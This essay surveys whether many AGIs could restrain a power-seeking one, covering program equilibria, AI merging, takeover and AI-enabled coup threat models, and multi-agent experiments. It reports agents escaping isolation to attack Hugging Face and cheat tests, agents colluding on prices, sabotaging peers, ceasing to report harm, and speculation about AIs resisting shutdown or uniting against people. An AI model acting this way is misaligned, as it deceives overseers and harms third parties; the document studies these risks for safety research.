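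Lessons drawn only from successful movements can mislead. Suppose that 40 oppositions united behind one candidate and eight of them defeated the leader, while ten others stayed divided and two of them won. Both groups won 20% of the time, so unity made no difference. But someone who studied only the ten winners would find that eight had united, and might conclude that unity was the key to victory. Corrales and Stokes avoid part of this problem by counting every episode of erosion, including those in which the leader stayed in office. Their advice about turnout still rests heavily on the six elections that leaders lost.

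Turkey's opposition did much of what the winning oppositions did but lost. In May 2023, six parties backed a single candidate for president, and 87% of voters turned out in the first round, but Erdoğan won the runoff with 52%. Venezuela's opposition seems to have won but did not take office. It united behind Edmundo González in July 2024, and its poll watchers collected tally sheets from more than 80% of the voting machines. The sheets indicated that González had beaten Nicolás Maduro by about two to one, but Maduro declared himself the winner, and the army stood by him.

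## Whether artificial general intelligences would check a defector better

Venezuela's opposition could prove it had the votes, but the military backed Maduro. Majorities also fail partly because people can't read each other's intentions, take days or weeks to organize, and fear prison. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do the full range of human intellectual work, might not share these limits. Researchers who would not trust any single AGI with great power have therefore considered a world with many AGIs of roughly equal power. If one became a defector, meaning it tried to escape all checks, the others could restrain it.

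The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in a draft paper that many AGIs would, on balance, be safer than one. Suppose each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning its values match humanity's. If one AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome, but if a large population survives, about a tenth of it will be on humanity's side. Even if most AGIs are not, people might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that AGIs might instead fight long wars in which people would be the civilian casualties.

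The aligned tenth of AGIs could hardly restrain the other nine-tenths alone, so the proposal also relies on unaligned AGIs, which have reason to stop a rival that would end their projects. Stopping a defector is therefore a public good among AGIs, and some of the obstacles that hamper people could hamper them too.

### Which human obstacles would remain

Participants are tempted to free ride when each one makes little difference. One of 100 equal AGIs makes far more difference to a coalition than one of ten million citizens makes to a revolt. If there are millions of AGIs, most will probably be copies, and copies may decide alike. In the earlier example, joining cost each citizen $500 and gained them one cent. Suppose ten million copies of one AGI face that choice, and each knows the others will choose as it does. If they all join, each gains one cent from every copy's participation, or $100,000,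 and ends up $99,500 better off, whereas each gets nothing if none joins.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should reason this way, since one copy's choice does not cause the others' choices. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* questions whether it is easy to cooperate even with a near-copy of oneself. A commenter asked what would happen if billions of digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, working all over the world, each decided that they should be in charge. The author expected most to end up working for whichever people they were closest to.

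Waiting for others to act should be less of a problem for AGIs, because they could exchange messages and count their supporters within seconds. If they could inspect each other, they also couldn't easily hide dissent. But a defector could use the same inspection to find out which opponents to disable first.

AGIs could also watch for small steps more patiently than voters do, but fighting any one step may still do an AGI more harm than the step itself. Party loyalty is not limited to humans either. In the terms of Svolik's model, an AGI that cared only about results would put no weight on the rules, so it would support a defector whose goals were close enough to its own. Like an officer in a coup, an AGI might also join the side it expected to win, because a victorious defector could delete or alter its opponents.

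### Agents that can read each other's programs

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that a game can change greatly when players can read each other's decision rules. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to let others use their private disk space. Suppose each gets 3 if both share and 1 if both refuse. If only one shares, the sharer gets 0 and the other gets 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both would normally refuse.

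Now suppose each programmer submits a program that can read the other program's text before choosing whether to share. One possible program shares if the other's text is identical to its own, and otherwise refuses. The table shows what a programmer gets by submitting different programs against this one.

| Program submitted | What the matching program does in response | Submitter's payoff |
|---|---|---|
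| An identical copy | Shares | 3 |
| One that always refuses | Refuses | 1 |
| One that always shares | Refuses | 0 |

The best reply to the matching program is a copy of it. If both programmers submit it, they both share, and neither can gain by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium. It needs no trust, court or second round. But two programs that always refuse are also in equilibrium, so the programmers still have to settle on the better equilibrium.

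Tennenholtz extended the idea to any number of players. Each program compares the texts of all the others, and if one differs, the rest keep that player's payoff as low as they can. Among 100 AGIs, this would also deal with free riders, because an AGI that meant to leave the punishing to others would have to submit a different program, and the others would treat it as a defector too.

Tennenholtz's proof covers only one deviation at a time. If two players deviate together, his program punishes the lower-numbered one, and the other may go unpunished. The players also cannot punish a deviator more than their power allows. If the strongest AGI can secure 80% of the world's resources whatever the others do, every program equilibrium must give it at least 80%. So readable programs may help AGIs maintain a balance of power, but they cannot create one.

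The matching program is also fragile, since it would refuse to cooperate with a friendly program that differed only by an extra space. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a sturdier program in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates how the other program would respond to it and does the same. Two such programs simulate each other simulating each other, but each layer has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after 20 layers on average. A program that always refuses gets 5 against this one in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, which is worse than the 3 from cooperating. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, the method doesn't generally work for three or more players. The paper offers an extension that does, but simulation can match the full range of Tennenholtz's results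 only if all the programs can draw on a shared source of randomness.

A neural network is much harder to read than a program of a few lines. Two AGIs could easily check whether their weights, the billions of numbers that govern their behaviour, were identical, but they may still act differently if their memories or instructions differ. If the weights differ, comparing them reveals little about what the other AGI will do. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* likens this to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. An AGI would also need proof that the other one was running the code it had shown. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that language models can write programs that analyse an opponent's code and adapt to it, but the code they analyse is a program written for the game, not another model's weights.

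### Merging instead of cooperating

The cryptographer Wei Dai (2008) suggested in *trade or merge?* that two AIs could work together by merging, building a third AI to pursue a combination of their goals. Companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep managers working for the owners. Dai thought merging might suit AIs much better than it suits companies.

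Suppose two AGIs are competing for 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 40. If the stronger one has an 80% chance of winning, it can expect 48 units from fighting, and the weaker one 12. Both do better by building a joint successor that devotes between 48 and 88 units to the stronger one's goals and the rest to the weaker one's. The division depends on what each could win by force, so anyone with no chance of winning, which might include people, has no claim to a share.

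Dai argued in a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, that trying to protect people by preserving human laws is probably futile, because AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that robots would keep the peace with the same laws that protected people, who could then live off their property like retirees in a foreign country. Dai also argued that an AI designed to let people shut it down or change it could not merge with one that lacked this design. Designers who want a controllable AI to stay competitive would therefore have to preserve its ability to coordinate with others.

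*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* objects that AIs may lack explicit utility functions, the numerical rankings of outcomes they would need to combine. Dai replied that such AIs could still negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values were a compromise. Dai also thought AIs that repeatedly improved themselves would probably end up with explicit values, which are easier to protect from drift and manipulation.

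Even if AGIs can merge, merging is a poor way to preserve checks because it can create the danger it is meant to prevent. If 60 out of 100 AGIs merged to stop a defector, the result would be a single AGI with 60% of the power, which the other 40 could not restrain.

### Copies that share a flaw

Developers would have strong reasons to run many copies of an AGI even if they trained only one. In *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo argues that we should then consider the whole group's abilities. He writes that the danger to chimpanzees came from millions of humans whose shared culture made them far more capable together, not from a single very intelligent human.

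Ngo thinks a collective would probably be less single-minded than one AGI of equal ability, because its members might want different things. But competition between members could push the group towards dangerous behaviour, and developers might find it hard to retrain the group because they couldn't tell which member had caused a good or bad result. He concludes that it isn't clear which would be safer if both were trained the same way.

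Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument from numbers also depends on whether the AGIs are independent. If all 100 are copies of one design, there is a 10% chance that they are all aligned and a 90% chance that none is. The table shows what happens when the 100 come from more designs, each with an independent 10% chance of being aligned.

| Number of independent designs | Chance that at least one is aligned |
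|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | over 99.9% |

Today's market is closer to the second row than to the last. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces. It warns that failures in these services could spread to many companies at once, whereas systems that rely on people are less likely to fail together. Even rival companies' models may not be fully independent, since developers use similar methods and data.

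The similarity that could help copies of an AGI overcome free riding could also make them defect together. If one copy concludes that now is a good time to seize power, the others may conclude the same from the same evidence, leaving nobody to restrain them.

### AGIs with human social instincts

A humanlike AGI is one built to share human social instincts, such as sympathy, fear of disapproval and concern for status. If it has these instincts in the same mix as people, it may also give way to a defector for the same reasons they do.

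Sympathy should make resistance more likely, for the reason Tännsjö gave. Fear of disapproval could encourage either resistance or surrender. Friends helped keep Hong Kong students marching, but many legislators at Vichy and in Berlin wanted above all to act as their colleagues did. AGIs that think much faster than people might hesitate and surrender in the same way within minutes. Concern for status could lead them to defer to the most capable AGI among them, which is also the one best placed to defect.

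Copies with identical instincts would also lack the varied thresholds that let action spread through a human crowd, as in Granovetter's riot example. If each of 100 copies joins only after seeing 20 others resist, none of them ever starts. Designers could lower the threshold for all of them, but then a false alarm might set off all 100 at once.

Nobody has tested these inferences on an AGI. Designers may be able to copy some instincts without others, but the same instinct often has both useful and harmful effects. For example, an AGI that did not care what others thought would be hard to intimidate into silence but also hard to shame into doing its share.

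### A defector with a head start

Some autocrats take years to remove the checks on their power, and opponents can make mistakes and try again. A defecting AGI might need much less time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the contest with three lengths of time: how long the leading AGI needs to prepare and carry out an attack, how long a rival needs to prepare a defence, and how far the rival lags behind in development. They assume that an attack permanently disempowers anyone who has no defence ready. The leader wins if

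attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 3 and the rival lags by 15. The rival is ready after 18 days, before the attack. Now suppose both AGIs work ten times faster, but the lag is still 15 days because it depends on when the rival's developers finished building it. The attack comes after 3 days, before the rival can defend itself. So unless greater speed also shortens the lag, it helps whichever side is already ahead, which may not be the majority.

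Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think it fairly likely that an attack would take less time than a defence and less time than the lag. Either condition is enough for the leader to win. More AGI projects would shorten the lag. But the basic model has only one attacker and one defender, so it gives little evidence about what a coalition could achieve.

A lead may also grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that if growth is super-exponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the last, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger even if everyone follows the same path. Suppose an AGI's resources double in 12 months, then in 6 more, then in 3, and so on, and a rival follows the same path three months behind. After a year the leader has about 1.2 times as much as the rival. After 21 months it has twice as much, and ten weeks later it has about five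 times as much. Such growth can't continue forever, but it might last long enough to end a balance of power.

### Whether attack is easier than defence

Defenders have to protect every weak point because an attacker needs only one, which *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* calls the "many-to-one" problem. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that the advantage may depend on how much both sides invest. Suppose a computer system has 100 flaws and each side finds any given flaw with the same probability. If that probability is 1%, the attacker has about a 63% chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed. The attacker's chance rises to almost 100% when the probability is 50%, then falls to about 63% at 99% and about 10% at 99.9%. More effort by both sides helps the defender only once the defender finds nearly every flaw.

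The AI researcher Steven Byrnes has argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that well-behaved AGIs may not be enough to protect people from a hostile one. According to Seth Herd's summary in a footnote to *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Byrnes focuses on attacks made before societies have strengthened their defences, especially attempts to provoke a nuclear war. In another post, which Max Ra quotes in a comment, Byrnes points out that an out-of-control AGI can steal, lie and cause disasters, and doesn't have to coordinate many different people. AGIs that obey the law, and the people who direct them, can't use those methods and do have to coordinate many people.

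Herd considers Byrnes's scenario less likely because he expects the first AGIs to follow human orders, but he reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. If many people each control a self-improving AGI, they are in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and the first to attack probably wins. The nuclear standoff has lasted, but it has only nine participants. Herd thinks the world could survive a handful of superintelligent AIs controlled by a few governments, though not indefinitely. One remedy he considers is universal surveillance by a loose coalition of AGIs and the people who direct them, which might end everybody's privacy.

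Attack may be easier in some domains than in others, but these arguments treat its ease as one general fact about the future. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* objects that there is no single balance between offence and defence. For example, a population of AGIs might be able to secure its computers against a defector but not its cities.

### Combining against people

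AGIs that can unite against a defector can also unite against people. Suppose ten AGIs agree to act together against any of them that takes more than its share. They could also agree to take what people own, divide it among themselves and treat any AGI that sides with people as the defector. Tennenholtz's result allows both agreements, as long as each AGI gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others worked against it. People could not join such agreements on equal terms, because nobody can read a human's reasoning the way AGIs could read one another's programs.

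The AGIs would not have to be much cleverer than people. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs of roughly human ability could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and would then have the advantage if they coordinated. They might not even have to coordinate well. A commenter on *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* notes that the conquistadors conquered much of the Americas while fighting each other.

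*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) considers whether people could stay safe by playing AGIs off against each other. It warns that the AGIs might collude, and that a single AGI with an incentive to seize power could destabilize the system. Its remarks about multiple AGIs are informal, because its formal results cover only one AGI facing a united humanity. It recommends arrangements, such as international agreements and ways to verify what AI systems do, under which no human faction would gain by turning an AGI on another faction.

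People therefore need AGIs to coordinate well against each other's power grabs but badly against humanity. Human institutions might help. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that no agent, group of agents or owner should be able to amass an outsized amount of power or computing capacity, and that overseers should carry out extra inspections of any that seek power excessively. People could enforce these limits while AGIs were still weak, long before anybody had to fight a defector. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor dispersed AI is automatically safe, because much depends on whether anyone can contest decisions and hold those who make them to account.

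### Replacing the people who can refuse

The defector may also be a person who commands AGIs. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the premise that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, which La Boétie and Hume would have recognized. In Seoul in 2024, a general could decline to pass on an order to drag legislators out of their chamber. If AI systems replace soldiers and officials, and their builders make them loyal to one leader, nobody is left to refuse. Strikes would also lose much of their force, because AI workers could replace the strikers. After taking power, the leader could even replace his own supporters.

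Suppose a coup requires ten military units to obey, and each commander independently has a 30% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 0.7^10, or about 3%. If copies of one AI control all ten units, and that AI has the same chance of refusing, the chance that all ten obey rises to 70%. If its builders have made it loyal to the coup's leader, the chance is close to 100%. Davidson and his co-authors add that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other forces did not intervene.

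They call this open replacement of people "singular loyalty" and describe two further dangers. An AI may have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the law or the public while serving one person. Or a few executives or officials may gain exclusive access to AI that outperforms human experts at strategy, weapons design or hacking. They cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch that the largest AI company will have enough computing power for about 10^23 operations per second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17, so the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of an AI as efficient as a brain.

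All three dangers depend on AI far beyond what existed in April 2025, when the analysis was written, and the first two also depend on governments or armies adopting it. Some of the capabilities have since come closer. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* applies the same analysis to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model from 2026 that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities by itself. According to the paper, the model is most relevant to exclusive access, because someone with such a tool might be able to take control of autonomous military systems once armies rely on them.

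Copying could also make refusal more dependable. If developers successfully train an AI to reject unlawful orders, its copies in all ten units will reject them. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to write rules against helping with coups, test whether their systems follow them and audit those systems for secret loyalties. They also want armies to buy AI from several suppliers, and they want no single person to be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but they think he could not remove all of them alone.

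Critics have questioned whether preventing human coups always makes people safer. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant suggested that leaders might use the fear of a coup to put allies in charge of AI companies or to speed up the race between the United States and China. A contributor also pointed out that if an AI takeover would be ten times as bad as a human one, even a small increase in the risk of AI takeover could outweigh the benefit of preventing human coups.

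The two risks may also rise together. Someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, since he could not easily use people to control it at the same time. Another comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that this would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself. An AI that can refuse a president has to judge which of his orders are unlawful. If it judges well, it can do what General Kwak says he did in Seoul, but an AI with goals of its own can use the same freedom to disobey a lawful order to shut down.

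## What experiments with groups of AI agents show

Nobody can yet observe how a population of AGIs would deal with a defector, so researchers have put groups of language-model agents into small versions of the same problems. An agent here is a language model that takes actions, such as paying into a fund, sending messages or running code, without a person directing each step.

### Contributing to a shared pool

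Experimenters usually study free riding with the public goods game. Each player gets some tokens and decides how many to put into a pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among the players, whatever each put in.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) tried this game on a model they had trained to work in teams. During training, one copy of the model acted as chief executive and hired up to eight others. They worked together on tasks such as building software, and every copy got the same reward for the team's result. The researchers saved the model at intervals over 200 training steps and tested each version on games it had not been trained on.

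After 50 training steps, the agents put about half of their tokens into the pool. The share rose to 81% after 100 steps, fell to 31% after 150 and was back to about half at the end. In 71% of the runs from step 150 onwards, no agent contributed in the final round, compared with 23% at step 100. Rewarding copies as a team therefore did not reliably make them contribute in a new situation. But when agents could punish each other, contributions stayed at 94–97% throughout training.

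Older models also varied widely. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven agents played 15 rounds. Each round, every agent got 20 tokens and could contribute them to a pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. If all seven contributed everything, each received 32. An agent that kept its 20 while the other six contributed everything ended up with about 47.

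In each round, the agents first chose to join either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group whose members could not. Members of the first group got another 20 tokens for this. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the person punished. If each of the other six spent one token on punishing the free rider, he would lose 18, which is more than the 15 he had gained. But each of the six would do better if the others paid for the punishment, so members can free ride on enforcement too.

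| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Free riders (5 tokens or fewer) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in a 2006 experiment | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0 |
| o1-preview (reasoning model) | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini (reasoning model) | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were new at the time, and some contributed much less than the others. One o1-mini agent wrote that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, mostly contributed a middling amount whatever the others did. The researchers could afford only one run of o1-preview, and all of these models are now well out of date.

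Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also describe GovSim, a 2024 study in which agents shared a limited resource and smaller models often used it up. In a similar fishing game, every version of the Avalon model asked for close to the sustainable catch, and the fish never ran out.

### Whether agents punish the right players

When the models in the table cooperated, they did so mainly by rewarding each other, while people in the same game relied more on punishment. A group that only rewards its members can do little against a defector who doesn't need the rewards.

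Agents may also punish the wrong players. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) repeated a human experiment using agents, with and without a punishment stage. The option to punish slightly lowered the agents' contributions, and those who contributed more received more punishment. Human free riders sometimes punish high contributors too, in revenge for being punished. The agents did not seem to be taking revenge, because the punishment they gave barely correlated with what they had received a round earlier. Some of the pattern could be measurement error, since a program converted the agents' written answers into numbers.

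This result is hard to reconcile with the Avalon model's high contributions when punishment was possible, but the two studies used different models and instructions. The high contributions also don't show that any agent paid to punish, because the threat of punishment may have been enough to produce them.

### Waiting for enough others

Zarov and colleagues also tested their model on a stag hunt, an assurance game. Each of eight agents could hunt hare, which guaranteed 4 tokens, or stag, which paid more but only if at least six agents chose it. During training, the share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful hunts in three rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47.

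The agents' written reasoning became more cautious rather than more selfish, with more references to the safety of the guaranteed payoff. After a round in which only four had chosen stag, one agent reasoned that six were unlikely to do so "without strong coordination" and chose hare. The townspeople who needed forty rebels stayed at home for the same reason. Later versions of the model also deliberated longer, but this may not have caused the caution, because so much else changed during training.

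If eight agents each had an independent 56% chance of choosing stag, at least six would do so in about 24% of rounds. The hunts actually succeeded about 49% of the time, so agents in the same group tended to choose alike, probably in part because they had all seen the same earlier rounds.

In another scenario, a crew of eight was running out of air, and two had to leave for the other six to survive. With the earlier versions of the model, enough agents left in time in all 270 runs. With the final version, the air ran out in 2 of 30 runs while six or seven agents were still aboard. The crew had drawn lots, but most of those drawn declined to go and nobody else volunteered. One of them wrote "Happy to go if the group thinks I should", waited for the group to decide, and was still aboard at the end.

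### Giving way to the group

Agents can also fail because nobody speaks up. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the better one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups running the other Claude models chose correctly only 17–36% of the time, although a single agent given all the facts was nearly always right.

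People do badly at this task too. They tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and someone with an awkward fact doesn't mention it or drops it once the others agree. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) had warned of such "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them. Anthropic's experiment was a milder test than asking a lone dissenter to hold out against a majority, because its agents did not begin with the right answer and then abandon it.

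In a second experiment, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could work out which scout was lying. Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85% however often the scout lied, while that of the Sonnet models, which are smaller members of the Claude family, fell to 62%. Making agents more suspicious of a lone source would help them here but hurt them in the first experiment, where the lone source was right.

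Agents running the same model also tend to act alike without pressure from each other. When 30 agents started a programming project together, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once. This similarity can also make collusion easy. Three to eight agents acting as competing sellers agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and matched prices to the penny when they had none.

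An older line of research examines how a group changes its mind. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had pairs of agents choose a name from a short list, and a pair succeeded if both chose the same one. Whole populations settled on a shared name. They then added a committed minority that always used a different name, and looked for the smallest minority that could overturn the convention, which they defined as 95% of recent pairings succeeding with the new name.

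For most models, the minority had 30 rounds to do this. The researchers tested a Llama model twice, once against a name its populations tended to adopt and once against one they tended to avoid. The process resembles a cascade, but an agent loses nothing by changing a name, while the second person to join a revolt may go to prison.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, most of the agents in a position to object to a harmful attack joined it instead. OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks, some of them accidentally impossible, and meant to keep the agents isolated. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find information that would help them cheat on the test.

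OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and not part of their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's project and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

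The agents in this group overcame the free-rider problem, but they did so on behalf of the wrongdoers. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would produce information for the others. Agents acting as recruiters pressured those with little left to lose.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson found no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the group. At least one decided not to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Anderson also notes that the 90% did not come from a fair sample, because agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests and was using models less inclined to refuse hacking requests.

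Other research suggests that being in a group can make agents behave worse. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that teams of agents could carry out unethical tasks even though each agent's model had received safety training. According to Anderson's summary, the teams often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone.

### Refusing without reporting

Zarov and colleagues built three scenarios to test what their model would do about serious wrongdoing, with 30 runs for each of ten versions of the model. In the first, agents could take control away from a committee of humans. In the second, engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored report on a dangerous product. The third was based on the July incident, with some agents instructed to pressure the others into joining a cyberattack.

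| Scenario | Agents that did the harmful thing | Reported to humans at step 50 | Reported to humans at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from a committee | None of 2,400 | Every run | At most 7% of runs |
| Signing a doctored report | 1% or fewer | 68% of engineers | 53% of engineers |
| Joining a cyberattack | None | 77% of runs | No runs |

The agents almost never did anything harmful themselves, but in two of the scenarios they largely stopped reporting problems. The reporting rate for the doctored safety report fell to about 37% during training and then recovered, and the difference between 68% and 53% could be due to chance. In most runs the agents still recognized the problem and considered reporting it. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training had not rewarded it, but they did not test this.

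Refusal is enough to stop a defector that needs the refuser's help, as Yoon needed General Kwak's. If the defector can find other helpers, refusal stops it only if someone also warns those who could intervene.

Agents can quickly restrain one another when their own work is at stake. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one program and told each to translate it into a different programming language, without mentioning the other copies. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began sabotaging each other's work, and some locked the others out of the system.

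The outcome depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out and then let them back in. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or not at all. All three agents were following their instructions, so none was a wrongdoer. A population of agents this ready to use force might restrain a defector, but it might also attack an innocent member it had misjudged.

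### When the referee can cheat

Even when agents complain, they need someone honest to rule on their complaints. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) simulated a society of agents in three organisations, A, B and C, where a central host ruled on complaints. When the host was honest, it blocked every attempted crime. When the host was dishonest, members of C committed 71 crimes over five runs, and it upheld none of the 42 complaints against them. It upheld all 55 false reports, and each led to the punishment of an innocent member of A or B.

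No agent in any run proposed removing a member of C. The victims and witnesses kept using the official procedure even though it never worked, much as Venezuela's opposition kept facing a Supreme Court that Maduro's allies had filled. When the organisations instead shared a record that no single host controlled, cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions.

When agents judge each other, a coordinated bloc can take control of the judging. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind test in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. Under the system's rules, every fraudulent proof in the tested runs was retracted. But about half the agents, acting together, could take over the juries that decided on punishments. Independent juries, or agents designated as police, resisted such takeovers better.

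The largest team in these reports avoided the problem because its members rarely had to judge one another. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents at Anthropic produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led the other 999, and they used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and an automatic grader checked each submission. A separate program examined every command before it ran.

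Lean would therefore reject an agent's faulty proof whether or not another agent objected. The result is good evidence that very large teams can work together when a machine can detect errors. But it doesn't help much in predicting whether agents would confront a colleague, and no program can detect a power grab as reliably as Lean detects a faulty proof.

### How far the results carry over to AGIs

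Current models learned from human writing, which includes a lot about public goods games and the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that free rides may be working out its own interest, or it may be repeating a textbook description of a rational player. AGIs built in another way might do neither. Results from models trained on human writing might seem more relevant to humanlike AGIs, although even these models differed from people in how they used rewards and punishment.

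The agents' instructions also matter. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models easily break public promises for their own benefit. But the players' rules ended with "Your goal is to maximize your final payout", so breaking a promise might show obedience as much as selfishness. Wording can't explain everything, though, because o1-mini free rode even when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal, and it still did so when they presented the game as a story.

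The agents in these games also had nothing to lose, because tokens are worth nothing to them and nobody can jail them or threaten their families. The games therefore leave out the fear that kept many Iranians and East Germans quiet. Most of the games had no position of power to seize. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) notes that existing tests for groups of agents left out competition for power, and adds managers and elections to the public goods game. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) studies corruption in a version where one leader can fine everybody else and nobody can fine the leader. This leader is closer to a rising autocrat, but still cannot change the rules to stay in charge.

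Most of the groups had ten members or fewer, and a single model's behaviour can change quickly. The share of its tokens that the Avalon model contributed fell from 81% to 31% within 50 training steps, so a test of one version is a poor guide to the next, let alone to an AGI. The results are more useful as warnings about particular designs than as predictions. If agents that refuse to do harm can still stop reporting it, developers can't assume that a group of agents will report harm because one agent behaves well. Zarov and colleagues plan to test whether rewarding agents during training for reporting harm would change this.
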